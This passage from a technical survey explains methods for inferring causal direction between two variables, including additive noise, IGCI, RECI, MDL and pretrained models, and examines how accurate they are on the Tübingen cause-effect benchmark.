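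### Why this should find the cause

Woodward applies the flagpole explanation to these methods. If X causes Y, then X and U are unconnected causes of Y, so by CSI they should be independent. If Y caused X, then Y and the backward noise should be independent instead. If we assume additive noise, they are not independent in the uniform example, because the spread of the backward noise would have to shrink to zero as Y approached 2 or −2, and nothing in the backward model explains why it would.

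Woodward also interprets the noise, U, as a natural soft intervention on Y. U is independent of X, so X does not change when U changes Y, which suggests that Y does not cause X. Whatever makes X vary is independent of U, and Y still changes with X, which suggests that X causes Y.

However, CSI does not determine the direction without the assumption about the form of the noise. An equation with independent noise always exists in each direction, as the percentile construction showed, and V is such a noise term for the uniform example. So we need a reason to prefer the direction in which the noise is additive. Mooij and colleagues treat this preference as an empirical assumption and a kind of Occam's razor. If Y caused X, the data could still fit an additive noise model from X to Y, but only if the distribution of Y and the mechanism that produces X from it happened to match in a special way.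 They consider such a match unlikely, but say they cannot calculate how unlikely.

### What goes wrong

A confounder, or common cause of both variables, can mislead this procedure. Suppose wind speed is a function of air pressure plus independent noise, and a barometer measures the pressure exactly. Then wind speed is also a function of the barometer reading plus independent noise, so the procedure would identify the reading as the cause of the wind. With a less accurate barometer, usually neither direction would fit. Klippert and colleagues note that dependent residuals in both directions suggest a confounder or a wrong model. Mooij and colleagues assume that there are no confounders and do not claim that their methods can tell a confounder from a cause.

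**Selection.** Suppose the sample in the uniform example includes only the half of cases in which |X| + |U| is at most 1. The points then fill a diamond, which is the shape of a square turned by 45 degrees. The backward residual is exactly independent of Y, and the forward residual depends on X. The procedure would choose the wrong direction, and more data would make the result look more certain.

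DirectLiNGAM assumes a linear relationship and can choose the wrong direction when the relationship is slightly curved. *Statistical Inference for Bivariate Functional Causal Discovery* (Prakash, Xia and Erosheva, 2026) tested it on simulated data in which Y depended on the 1.5th power of X's distance from a fixed point and the method's other assumptions held. DirectLiNGAM chose the wrong direction in all 100 datasets, each with 3,000 observations.

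Even when the effect is regressed on the cause, errors in the estimated curve can make the residuals depend slightly on the cause. A standard independence test may therefore reject a true model, and Mooij and colleagues knew of no threshold that would reliably prevent this. They instead compare how strongly the residuals depend on the input in each direction. They prove that, with a suitable regression method and enough data, this comparison finds the right direction if an additive noise model holds in exactly one direction.

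The choice of regression method can greatly affect accuracy. Klippert and colleagues averaged about 90% accuracy over 19 benchmarks, most of them simulated, with a network pretrained on many tables of data. A version with simpler fitted curves averaged 75%. Huang and Zhou note that the running time of kernel tests, which include the Hilbert-Schmidt criterion, can grow with the square of the sample size. The results also depend on the choice of kernel, the function that defines how similar two values are.

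### Measurement scale

Some popular methods choose the graph with the smallest total squared error instead of testing independence. A variable with no causes in the graph adds its variance to that error. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) shows that, for two variables in a linear model, these methods pick the variable with the smaller variance as the cause.

In the uniform example, X has variance 1/3 and Y has variance 2/3. The total error is 2/3 if X is the cause and 5/6 if Y is, so the method correctly picks X. But if X is a length in metres and is recorded in decimetres instead, its variance becomes 33.3 and the totals become 33.7 and 17.3. The method then picks Y, even though a change of units should not affect the inferred direction.

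This mattered because researchers had been testing such methods on simulated data that favored the methods. In the usual simulations, each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, and most weights are larger than 1 in absolute value, so variance tends to increase from cause to effect. Reisach and colleagues measured the share of causal paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. It averaged above 94% in their simulations, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

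They then wrote a deliberately crude method that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. It matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two leading algorithms that search for the whole graph at once. When the researchers rescaled every variable to have variance 1, the crude method did no better than a random order, and NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise variances did far worse. In a real dataset of protein measurements, the share was only 57%, so sorting by variance would help little there.

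Rescaling only partly fixes the benchmarks. In simulated chains, the correlation between neighbouring variables tends to grow along the chain from cause to effect, and a rule based on this pattern still does better than chance on rescaled data.

Changing units does not affect tests of independence, so comparing residuals avoids this problem. DirectLiNGAM gives the same answer in any units, although the original LiNGAM, which is based on independent component analysis, may not. After a nonlinear change of scale, an additive noise method that worked on the original scale may fail, because noise that is additive in Y is generally not additive in, for example, the logarithm of Y. The post-nonlinear model allows for this, since h can include the change of scale.

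### Letting the data be inconclusive

Most software for these methods always returns a direction. Prakash and colleagues reviewed the field and found no general framework for statistical inference that covered linear, additive and post-nonlinear models. They propose testing each direction separately, with a test that checks both whether the equation fits and whether the residuals are independent of the predictor. There are four possible outcomes:

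- If the test rejects only Y → X, the data favour X → Y.
- If it rejects only X → Y, the data favour Y → X.
- If it rejects both, the model is probably wrong.
- If it rejects neither, the direction may not be identifiable, or the sample may be too small.

The table compares this approach with DirectLiNGAM on simulated data in which X causes Y. Each row covers 100 datasets of 3,000 observations.

| Simulated data | DirectLiNGAM | Separate tests |
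|---|---|---|
| Linear, clearly non-Gaussian noise | 100% right | 100% right |
| Linear, slightly non-Gaussian noise | 96% right, 4% wrong | 70% right, 30% inconclusive |
| Linear, all Gaussian | 45% right, 55% wrong | 100% inconclusive |
| Slightly curved | 100% wrong | 100% inconclusive |

The separate tests never gave the wrong direction in these simulations, but they gave no answer for 30% of the datasets in the second row, where DirectLiNGAM was nearly always right.

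Researchers who use LiNGAM sometimes measure its reliability by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from their own data and running the method on each. This worked tolerably in the Gaussian case, where the bootstrap samples split 43% to 57% between the two directions. In the curved case it was misleading, because every bootstrap sample supported the wrong direction. Bootstrapping measures how stable an answer is, and a method that relies on a false assumption can give the same wrong answer every time. Prakash and colleagues also bootstrap, but they record how often each of the four outcomes occurs. In the curved case, the test rejected both directions in every bootstrap sample.

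There is also a theoretical reason to allow inconclusive results. Prakash and colleagues report that Genin and Mayo-Wilson have shown that, under common assumptions, there may be no uniformly consistent method, meaning one that guarantees a low error rate for every system that satisfies the assumptions once the sample is large enough. However large the sample, a system can be too close to an exception, such as the linear Gaussian case, for the sample to distinguish the two.

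Testing each direction separately does not protect against every false assumption. With the accurate barometer and a large enough sample, the tests would usually reject only the direction from wind to barometer, so the barometer would appear to be the cause. With the selected sample from the uniform example, they would reject only the true direction.

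## Direction without noise: a cause that carries no information about its mechanism

Methods that compare residuals need noise. If Y = X² exactly and X lies between 0 and 1, then X is the square root of Y, and the residuals are zero in both directions. The data can still contain evidence of the causal direction, because a cause and its mechanism usually have separate origins.

Within a single dataset, VRI (the independence of cause and mechanism) means that neither P(cause) nor the mechanism helps us describe the other. This independence usually fails in the wrong direction, because P(effect) and the reversed mechanism, from effect back to cause, both depend on P(cause) and the original mechanism, so they tend to share information. Woodward compares them to two effects of a common cause.

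Suppose half of a country's weather stations are on a plain at sea level and half are on a plateau at 2,000 metres. Air cools by about 6.5°C per kilometre, so if the plain averages 15°C, the plateau averages about 2°C, with several degrees of local variation. The stations' altitudes depend on geology and on where people built them, neither of which has anything to do with why air cools as it rises. The temperatures form two clusters, whose positions depend on both the terrain and the cooling rate.

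Estimating altitude from temperature also requires knowing the terrain. Using the cooling rate alone, we would place a station that records 7°C at about 1,200 metres. But no station is at that height, so this one must be in a cold spot on the plain or a warm spot on the plateau. The terrain therefore affects both the distribution of temperatures and the rule for estimating altitude from temperature. If temperature were the cause, it would be a strange coincidence for the two to be linked in this way.

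Janzing, in *The principle of independent conditionals and the Arrow of Time*, gives the example of a solar cell, where the cause is the radiation reaching each square centimetre and the effect is the power it generates. Moving the cell into the shade changes the distribution of the cause, and using a more efficient cell changes the mechanism. It is hard to think of anything that would change the distribution of power without also changing how we should infer radiation from power. Woodward treats the absence of shared information between cause and mechanism as a fallible sign that the mechanism would stay the same if the cause changed.

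### Measuring shared information

Statistical independence cannot express this idea directly, because a distribution and a mechanism are each a single object, not variables that take different values in different cases. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2008; journal version 2010) uses Kolmogorov complexity instead. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string s, written K(s), is the length of the shortest program that prints s and then stops. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly needs a program about a million bits long.

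The algorithmic mutual information of two strings is the number of bits we save by describing them together:

I(s : t) = K(s) + K(t) − K(s, t)

Two strings are algorithmically independent if this is zero, up to a constant that does not depend on the strings. Long strings can be identical and still share little information. Janzing and Schölkopf imagine two people who each choose a string of 1,000 binary digits and write down the same one. We would suspect them of copying until we noticed that the digits were the start of π. A short program can print those digits, so both people could easily have thought of them separately.

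The algorithmic Markov condition is the causal Markov condition with strings in place of random variables. Under this condition, each string is algorithmically independent of its non-effects, given the shortest description of its direct causes. Janzing and Schölkopf derive this from a model in which every mechanism is a program that computes a string from its direct causes and an extra input. The model assumes that the extra inputs are algorithmically independent of each other.

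With only two strings, the condition does not determine the direction. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) explains that describing x first and then y takes as many bits as describing y first and then x, up to a constant. To find the direction, Janzing and Schölkopf treat P(X) and P(Y given X) as objects in their own right. If X causes Y and nothing else connects the source of X to the mechanism, these two objects should be algorithmically independent. Then, up to a constant,

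K(P(X, Y)) = K(P(X)) + K(P(Y given X)).

P(Y) and P(X given Y) together also determine the joint distribution, so their total complexity is at least K(P(X, Y)), and higher if they share information. *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* (2023) describes the resulting rule of choosing the direction with the lower total.

Janzing and Schölkopf's main example is a cause with two values that shifts a bell curve. Suppose workers use a machine's two settings equally often. The lengths of the rods it makes follow a bell curve with a mean of 98 mm at one setting and 102 mm at the other, and a standard deviation of 1 mm at both. To describe this in the causal direction, we need a probability of one half for each setting and the numbers 98, 102 and 1 for the mechanism.

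In the other direction, we need the same three numbers to describe the two-humped distribution of lengths. We also need a curve for the probability that a rod came from the higher setting. It rises from 12% at 99.5 mm to 88% at 100.5 mm. The position and steepness of this curve follow from 98, 102 and 1, so describing it separately repeats information. If we moved the curve by a millimetre and left the distribution of lengths alone, the rods from each setting would no longer follow a bell curve.

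This is enough to reject length as the cause without considering the other direction. If both directions fail the test, Janzing and Schölkopf reject both and suspect a confounder, selection or feedback.

The same theory supports the additive noise methods. Mooij and colleagues could not calculate how unlikely it is for an additive noise model to fit in the wrong direction. Janzing and Steudel (2009), in *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory*, prove lower bounds on how much information P(effect) and the reversed mechanism would have to share if the fitted direction were wrong. The argument is weaker when the supposed effect has a simple distribution, such as the triangular one that results from adding two uniform variables.

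### Why nobody can compute it

No program can compute K(s) for every string s. To find the shortest program that prints s, we would have to run all the shorter ones, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop.

Researchers also have only a sample from the true distribution. Even a biased coin's distribution would have infinite complexity if no program could compute its probability of heads. Janzing and Schölkopf suggest describing probabilities only to a certain accuracy, but then the answer depends on the accuracy chosen. And "up to a constant" is precise only for strings of increasing length, so for any particular dataset, someone has to decide how much shared information is too much.

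Practical methods therefore look for one specific kind of shared information, or measure complexity within a limited class of models.

### Slope and density

Information-geometric causal inference (IGCI) looks for a correlation between the slope of a function and the density of its input. Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues (2010), in *Inferring deterministic causal relations*, developed it for the case in which Y = f(X) exactly and f is invertible. In the simplest version, we rescale both variables to run from 0 to 1 and assume that f is increasing. The method assumes that if X causes Y, then

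∫ log f′(x) P(x) dx = ∫ log f′(x) dx.

The left side is the average log slope over the cases in the data, and the right side is the plain average over the interval from 0 to 1. They are equal if X is no more common where f is steep than where it is flat.

If this holds for f, it must fail for the inverse function g unless f is a straight line. Where f is flat, many values of X map to a narrow range of Y, so Y is dense and g is steep there. *Information-geometric approach to inferring causal directions* (Janzing, Mooij and colleagues, 2012) proves that the density of Y and the log slope of g are then positively correlated.

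For example, suppose Y = X² and X is uniform between 0 and 1. The table divides the values of X into four equal groups.

| X | Y | Average density of Y | Average slope of √Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.06 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.06 to 0.25 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.56 to 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The last two columns are identical. If Y were the cause, its density would have to match the slope of the square-root function everywhere for X to be uniform.

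In the causal direction, f′(x) = 2x. X is uniform, so the average of log f′(x) over the cases equals the plain average, and both are log 2 − 1, or about −0.31. In the other direction, the slope of the square root is 1/(2√y). The average of its log over the cases is about +0.31, while the plain average is about −0.19. The difference of 0.5 is the covariance between density and log slope.

The derivative 2x is zero at x = 0, so log f′ goes to minus infinity there and the inverse, the square root, has an infinite slope. The theorem assumes that the inverse is differentiable, so strictly it does not cover this example. But all the integrals are finite and the inequality still holds.

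Researchers need only the average log slope over the cases, and choose X as the cause if it is negative. They estimate it by sorting the data by X and averaging the log of the slope between neighbouring points. A curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has an average slope of 1, and when positive numbers average 1, their logs average 0 or less. So if the assumption holds, the average log slope is negative in the causal direction. In the other direction, it is the same number with the opposite sign.

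The score also equals the entropy of Y minus the entropy of X, where entropy measures how evenly a variable fills its range. IGCI therefore chooses the variable with the higher entropy as the cause. Applying a nonlinear function to a variable tends to reduce its entropy. This is partly why Janzing lists the opposite choice as a wrong approach, though someone might make it because physical entropy tends to increase with time.

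### The choice of reference distribution

The plain average treats the uniform distribution as having no structure, and measures the structure of X by how far its distribution is from uniform. Daniušis and colleagues also use a Gaussian reference. For this, researchers rescale both variables to have mean 0 and variance 1 instead of a range from 0 to 1. IGCI then chooses the variable that is closer to Gaussian as the cause.

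This changes the score by log(σ_X/σ_Y), where σ is the standard deviation on the 0-to-1 scale. In the squaring example, the score changes only from −0.31 to −0.34. But suppose X is uniform and f turns it into a bell curve centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The score is then −0.88 with the uniform reference, which correctly implies that X is the cause, but +0.18 with the Gaussian reference, which wrongly implies that Y is. If we swap the variables, so that a bell-shaped cause has a uniform effect, only the Gaussian reference gives the right answer.

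Daniušis and colleagues found that such disagreements were surprisingly rare in their experiments. Janzing and colleagues recommend the uniform reference if the variable naturally has a limited range and the Gaussian otherwise, but call this choice the most delicate part of the method. Mooij and colleagues leave open how to choose.

The uniform reference is also sensitive to outliers. Suppose a large sample from the squaring example includes one faulty reading of X = 2. Rescaling X squeezes all the other values into the lower half of the range, which lowers the entropy of X to about −0.69. The entropy of Y is still −0.31, so IGCI now chooses Y as the cause.

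### Where IGCI breaks

Even if a function and a distribution have separate origins, they can be correlated by chance, especially if both are simple. Suppose f has a slope of 0.4 for the lower half of X and 1.6 for the upper half, and 80% of the cases are in the upper half. Y is then exactly uniform, and IGCI with the uniform reference chooses Y as the cause. Such a match is not very unlikely when f has only two pieces. Janzing and colleagues prove that the assumption is likely to hold approximately if f has many pieces with independently chosen slopes and X is spread over many of them. So IGCI works better with wiggly functions and distributions than with smooth ones that differ from the reference over large regions.

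Evolution or design can also match a cause to its mechanism. If an organism benefits from being able to control Y, X may shift over time towards values where a small change in X makes a big difference to Y. Janzing and colleagues say such cases could violate the assumption spectacularly and call them a fundamental limitation.

The theory requires Y to be an exact function of X, with no noise. If Y = X + noise, where the noise is Gaussian but X is not, then Y is closer to Gaussian than X, so the entropy version with a Gaussian reference gives the wrong direction. Noise also affects the version based on slopes, since points with almost the same X may have very different Y. Janzing and colleagues argue, partly heuristically, that noise with a sharp peak and long tails favours the right answer, while flatter noise, such as uniform noise, favours the wrong one. On noisy simulated data, the accuracy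 of the version with the Gaussian reference was close to chance unless they ignored most of the less decisive scores.

IGCI also assumes that there are no confounders. A confounder could make two variables exact functions of each other, and the score would usually still favour one direction. IGCI cannot reject both directions, which the algorithmic theory allows.

### Many dimensions: the trace method

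If X and Y each have many components, as images do, VRI can reveal the causal direction even when the relationship is linear and all the variables are Gaussian. *Telling cause from effect based on high-dimensional observations* (Janzing, Hoyer and Schölkopf, 2009) considers Y = AX, where A is a matrix. If A is unrelated to the distribution of X, it should not systematically amplify the components of X that vary most.

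The table gives a simple case in which A multiplies each of four components by its own gain. The squared gain is the factor by which A multiplies that component's variance.

| Component | Variance of X | Squared gain, X to Y | Variance of Y | Squared gain, Y to X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 0.25 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 0.625 |

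From X to Y, the average variance of X times the average squared gain is 6.25, which equals the average variance of Y. From Y to X, the same calculation gives 3.9, but the average variance of X is 2.5. The reversed matrix shrinks the components that A amplified, which tend to have a large variance in Y.

For a general matrix, the condition is

τ(AΣAᵀ) ≈ τ(Σ) τ(AAᵀ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of X, and τ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries divided by their number. The researchers prove that if we fix A and rotate the distribution of X at random, this is very likely to hold approximately in high dimensions. The method estimates A by linear regression in each direction and chooses the direction in which the two sides are closer. If they are about equally close, it gives no answer.

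In nearly noise-free simulations, five dimensions and ten observations were enough for reliable results. Given images of handwritten digits and filtered copies of them, the method usually identified the originals. It became much less accurate when the noise was stronger than the signal, largely because estimates from a sample were biased, and it did much better with the true covariances. The method also fails if A amplifies every direction equally, since the reversed matrix then passes the test too. Random rotations make sense only if the components are comparable, as pixels are, so the method doesn't suit data such as a patient's age, weight and blood pressure.

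### Comparing regression errors

Regression error based causal inference (RECI) fits a curve in each direction and chooses the direction with the smaller average squared error. Unlike the additive noise methods, it does not test whether the residuals are independent of the predictor. *Analysis of cause-effect inference by comparing regression errors* (2018) proves that the error is larger when predicting the cause from the effect, provided that the noise is small and that the function, the noise and the distribution of the cause are independent in the relevant sense.

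Suppose X is uniform between 0 and 1, f has a slope of 0.5 in the lower half and 1.5 in the upper half, and Y is f(X) plus a small amount of noise that is equally large everywhere. Predicting X from Y in effect divides the noise by the slope, which multiplies the squared error by 4 in the lower half and by 0.44 in the upper half. The average squared error is about 2.2 times as large as in the causal direction, because flat stretches increase the error more than steep stretches reduce it.

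The two errors are comparable only if the variables are on a common scale, so the choice of scaling matters here too. If both variables have variance 1, fitting a straight line gives the same error in both directions, no matter how non-Gaussian the data are. The regression method also affects the answer. The paper reports that simple curves that underfit the data did reasonably well, but leaves open whether this is because mechanisms tend to be simpler in the causal direction.

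### Description length

Minimum description length (MDL) methods are closer to the original idea. They replace Kolmogorov complexity with the number of bits needed to describe the data using a limited class of models. For the direction from X to Y, the total is

L(X) + L(function) + L(Y given X and the function).

The last term is the cost of recording the residuals. The methods compute the total in both directions and choose the smaller one.

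*Telling Cause from Effect using MDL-based Local and Global Regression* (2017) introduced SLOPE, which fits one function to all the data and adds local functions for repeated values of X if they shorten the total description length. LCUBE, from *Identifying Causal Direction via Dense Functional Classes* (2025), uses smooth curves made of cubic pieces. COMIC, from *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression* (2025), averages over many possible models instead of choosing one.

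These totals are upper bounds on the true complexity, since a model outside the class might describe the data in fewer bits. If the class fits the reversed mechanism better than the real one, the method can give the wrong direction.

Another problem is that these methods hardly measure L(X), as *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (Brogueira and Figueiredo, 2026) points out. LCUBE assumes a uniform distribution for whichever variable is the proposed cause, so L(X) and L(Y) cancel. SLOPE also assumes a uniform distribution, and COMIC assumes a Gaussian, whatever the data look like. When Brogueira and Figueiredo chose the direction in real datasets using only the difference between L(X) and L(Y), the values from SLOPE, COMIC and two similar methods did little or no better than chance.

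This omits half of the theory, because the distribution of the effect is supposed to contain traces of the mechanism. It also makes the methods resemble RECI. In the example with slopes of 0.5 and 1.5, a standard Gaussian code needs about 580 more bits to record 1,000 residuals in the wrong direction than in the right one. LCUBE adds only about 5 bits for each extra parameter of the function, so the regression errors would almost entirely determine the answer.

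Brogueira and Figueiredo propose measuring L(X) as the number of bits needed to record X to a suitable precision, which they set with a rule for choosing the width of histogram bins. This measure was competitive with the best existing methods when combined with a standard measure for the mechanism.

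## How often the two-variable methods are right

Most evidence about accuracy on real data comes from one collection, the Tübingen cause-effect pairs. Mooij and colleagues describe version 1.0, which has 100 pairs of variables from 37 datasets. One pair is the altitude and average temperature of 349 German weather stations. Others are the age and shell weight of abalone, the size and rent of apartments, and the cement content and strength of concrete. The collection has since grown to 108 pairs.

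The compilers chose pairs with at least a few hundred observations, a significant causal relationship, and a direction that was known or obvious from the meaning of the variables. For many pairs nobody could intervene to confirm the direction, so the compilers relied on judgement. Most of these judgements seem safe. For example, apartment size is treated as a cause of rent, and raising the rent would not enlarge an apartment. A few are more debatable, such as sunspots as a cause of global temperature. Mooij and colleagues also accept that hidden common causes and selection may account for part of the correlation in some pairs.

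Many pairs are near-duplicates. Seven come from the same abalone dataset. Age is the cause in all seven, and the effect is a different measure of size in each, so a method that gets one right will probably get the rest right. Each of these pairs therefore has a weight of 1/7. With similar weights for the other datasets, the 100 pairs count as only 37.

### Additive noise against IGCI

Mooij and colleagues (2016) tested 37 variants of two kinds of method: additive noise methods, which compare residuals, and IGCI, which compares slope with density. They used 95 of the real pairs and 400 simulated ones, and made every method choose a direction for every pair.

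The original additive noise method was right on 63% of the real pairs by weight, plus or minus 10 percentage points. Its AUC, which measures whether its more confident answers were more reliable, was 0.74, plus or minus 0.05. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. The additive noise methods that used the Hilbert-Schmidt criterion were right 63% to 85% of the time across the real and simulated data, even though the simulated noise was not additive.

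IGCI was much less stable. In earlier tests on a smaller collection, it was right about 80% of the time. On the larger one, the original versions did better than chance, but those using the uniform reference distribution fell to chance when the researchers added noise a billionth the size of each variable's standard deviation. Such noise is too small to matter causally, but it separates values that rounding had made identical. With the Gaussian reference, accuracy on the simulated data ranged from below chance to above 90%. *Graph Dirichlet Energy for Fitting-Free Bivariate Causal Inference* (2026) lists one version of IGCI as right on 20% of 100 simulated pairs and another as right on all of them.

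One of the best versions of IGCI on the real pairs only compared each variable's standard deviation with its range. Mooij and colleagues could not explain why this worked. They concluded that additive noise was the more dependable approach, but that there were too few pairs to show that any method beat chance. Because they had tried 37 variants, an accuracy of 65% would have been significant only with about 120 independent pairs.

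### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Brogueira and Figueiredo ran the largest recent comparison, testing 17 existing methods and four versions of their own method. Accuracy ranged from 45.5% to 73.3%. *One Ruler* (Stienstra, 2026) tested fewer methods under stricter rules. It used the same 102 pairs for nearly all of them, applied the official weights, allowed no tuning, and required an answer for every pair.

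Three other papers tested some of the same methods while proposing something new: one by Chen and colleagues, *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* by Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025), and *FoundCause* by Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026). The table gives percentages of correct answers. HECI is a method that allows for varying noise.

| Comparison | Additive noise | IGCI | RECI | HECI | SLOPE |
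|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 65 | – | 64 | 61 | – |
| Brogueira and Figueiredo, 2025 | 39.7 | 65.1 | 70.2 | – | 71.5 |
| Brogueira and Figueiredo, 2026 | 60.4 | 60.9 | 70.5 | 70.5 | 73.3 |
| Stienstra | – | 66.1 | 70.7 | – | 77.2 |
| Blöbaum and colleagues | – | – | 63.7 | 68.9 | – |

The 39.7% for additive noise comes from a version with a faster independence test. IGCI scored 66.1% with the uniform reference and 54.5% with the Gaussian one. LiNGAM, which assumes a linear relationship, does badly on real pairs. *Causal Discovery via Statistical Power (CDSP)* (2026) reports 44% for LiNGAM and 62% for the method it proposes.

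Stienstra used an ordinary file compressor, bz2, to infer the correct direction for 74.7% of the pairs by weight. To test whether X causes Y, he rounded both variables to 256 levels, sorted the values of Y by X, took the differences between neighbours and compressed them. He then did the same with X sorted by Y, and adjusted for how well each variable compresses on its own. If Y is a smooth function of X plus noise, Y should compress better when sorted by X than X does when sorted by Y. On the 100 pairs used for SLOPE, the compressor scored 76.0%, not significantly different from SLOPE's 77.2%.

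This is a working paper by one author, who wrote it to present the compressor. Its 95% interval for the compressor's accuracy is wide, from 63% to 85%. The paper also puts the probability that guessing would do as well at 3.7 in 10 million, the same as getting at least 76 of 102 coin tosses right. That calculation treats the pairs as independent, but they are not. If they are equivalent to only 37 independent pairs, the probability is about 1 in 800. In the larger comparison, SLOPE and RECI scored 73.3% and 70.5%, which still supports the main finding.

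Brogueira and Figueiredo's results on simulated data make the high scores harder to interpret. SLOPE and RECI were each right on only 18% of the pairs in one simulated set with additive noise. LCUBE, another description-length method, was right on every pair in that set and in four others, but on only 58.9% of the real pairs. So the methods that do best on the real pairs may be relying on something common among those pairs that is not part of the methods' underlying theory.

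### Pretrained causal-discovery models

Researchers can train a neural network on many simulated datasets with known causal graphs and then apply it to new data, instead of deriving a rule from an assumption. One such network, FoundCause by Blöbaum and colleagues, has about 139 million parameters and was trained on tables with between 2 and 50 variables. Given a table of data, it computes a probability for each possible arrow in the causal graph.

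| Method | Unweighted accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 76.5% | 68.4% |
| CDFM (pretrained) | 67.6% | 57.4% |
| TabCausal (pretrained) | 65.7% | 61.0% |
| HECI | 60.3% | 68.9% |
| SLOPPY (a variant of SLOPE) | 60.3% | 69.8% |

FoundCause got 78 of 102 pairs right, far more than any other method in the test, but its weighted score was slightly lower than those of two older methods. Its errors were concentrated in pairs with large weights, which come from datasets that supply only one or a few pairs. The weighted score is the better guide to how well a method will do in an unfamiliar field.

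Blöbaum and colleagues give the network 45 statistics for each pair of variables, including measures of correlation and asymmetry, along with the raw data. In a test on 14 datasets with more variables, leaving out these statistics lowered the score for correct arrows from 0.53 to 0.17, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A network trained on simulations still relies on assumptions. If both causal directions can produce the same data, the network can only favour the one that was more common in its training set.

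### Why published figures differ

Published tests have used different sets of between 95 and 108 pairs. Klippert and colleagues, for example, leave out pairs with a binary variable. Weighting the pairs can raise or lower a score by up to ten points, as the table shows, and can reverse a ranking.

Measured accuracy also depends on whether a method may abstain. The published accuracy of SLOPE is 82.4%. Using its authors' stored results, Stienstra obtained 81.7% when counting only the pairs SLOPE had answered and 77.2% when it had to answer all of them. SLOPE had skipped only two pairs, but they can make that much difference if each is the only pair from its dataset and both forced answers are wrong.

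Leaving some pairs undecided is sensible if researchers report how often they do it. The compressor was 88.4% accurate on the half of the pairs for which its confidence was highest. Huang and Zhou's test, which can leave a pair undecided, was right about 70% of the time when it gave a direction. When two versions of the test had to give a direction for all 98 pairs, their accuracies were 54.1% and 66.3%.

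Some papers instead report a method's average accuracy as it answers more and more of the pairs, starting with those it is most confident about. In Brogueira and Figueiredo's comparison, SLOPE scored 86.4% by this measure and 73.3% on plain accuracy.

The last difference is tuning. According to Stienstra, RECI's developers tried several settings and reported the one that scored highest on the test data, and fixing the type of curve in advance lowers RECI's accuracy to 63–65%. He also traces a widely quoted figure of 77.5% for RECI to a copying error. Chen and colleagues report 70% for their best method, but using its best configurations. With only about 37 independent pairs, choosing the best of several settings can easily add a few points by luck.

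### Which pairs the methods get wrong

**Discrete variables.** The compressor was right on only 42% of pairs in which the variable with fewer distinct values had between 15 and 50. These pairs make up a third of the collection. It was right on about 80% of pairs in which both variables had more than 50 distinct values. Sorting by a variable with few distinct values can produce long runs of identical values, which compress well regardless of the causal direction.

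Rounding can also help a method pick the right direction without detecting anything causal. In the Tübingen pairs, causes tend to be more discrete than effects, partly because people record ages in whole years, and a method could exploit this difference. Brogueira and Figueiredo checked their own method on pairs in which both variables had many distinct values, and it did about as well as before.

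Stienstra tested small samples by keeping only some of the observations from the pairs with long records. With 30 observations, the compressor's accuracy was 50.3%. With up to 250, it was between 55% and 61%, compared with 76.7% for the full records. Its scores in small samples were often large, so users could not tell from them that the answers were guesses.

Stienstra tested the compressor on exact, reversible functions and expected it to do no better than chance, but its accuracy was 78% for one S-shaped curve and 0% for a cubic. The score therefore depends partly on how the shape of the curve interacts with the rounding. Nearly linear relationships are also difficult. Mooij and colleagues thought that many of the real relationships were too linear for IGCI, and Huang and Zhou found that their undecided pairs tended to be linear.

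A hidden confounder harms these methods less when X also causes Y than when the confounder explains the whole correlation. In simulations by Mooij and colleagues, additive noise methods still did reasonably well when a confounder was about as strong as the direct effect.

Stienstra simulated 500 pairs of variables with a direct effect and 500 with only a common cause. The compressor's scores were typically about six times as large for the direct pairs, which made up 96% of the top quarter of scores. SLOPE's confidence was slightly higher for the confounded pairs. Small effects and heavy noise could also lower the compressor's score, so a low score does not prove confounding.

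FoundCause has a separate output for hidden common causes. When Blöbaum and colleagues hid 15% of the variables in their 14 datasets, it scored only 0.09 out of 1 at finding the pairs that shared a hidden cause.

### What the benchmark samples

Most of these methods assume that the rows of a dataset are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025) argue that real datasets usually satisfy only a weaker condition, exchangeability, which means that the order of the rows does not affect their joint probability.

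Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between an urn of mostly black balls and an urn of mostly white ones, then repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back. An observer who doesn't know which urn it is should treat the draws as exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter, but not as independent, because seeing a black ball raises the probability that the next is black. In a real dataset, the unknown urn corresponds to the mechanism and the distributions of unmeasured influences. Brogueira and Figueiredo judged that 74.4% of the Tübingen datasets were exchangeable but not independent, because they had unmeasured influences with unknown distributions. Another 15.3% were time series, in which the order of the rows matters.

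On this view, a method's accuracy on the benchmark is an average over whatever mechanisms the compilers happened to collect. To imitate this mixture of mechanisms, Brogueira and Figueiredo simulated datasets with eight kinds of function and three kinds of distribution, and adjusted the proportions until nine methods scored much as they do on the real pairs. When they left a method out of the adjustment, its accuracy on the simulated pairs differed from its accuracy on the real pairs by about 5 points on average, compared with 7 to 18 points for four older simulated collections. A network trained only on the new simulations was right on 67.0% of the real pairs on average.

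This is good evidence that a varied mixture of mechanisms matters, but weaker evidence against assuming independence within a dataset, because the simulation fixes the mechanism once and then draws every row independently. Exchangeability also does not reveal the direction in a single dataset, which comes from only one environment. A related algorithm that uses exchangeability to find the direction needs data from many environments, such as 100.

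### From the benchmark to a new pair

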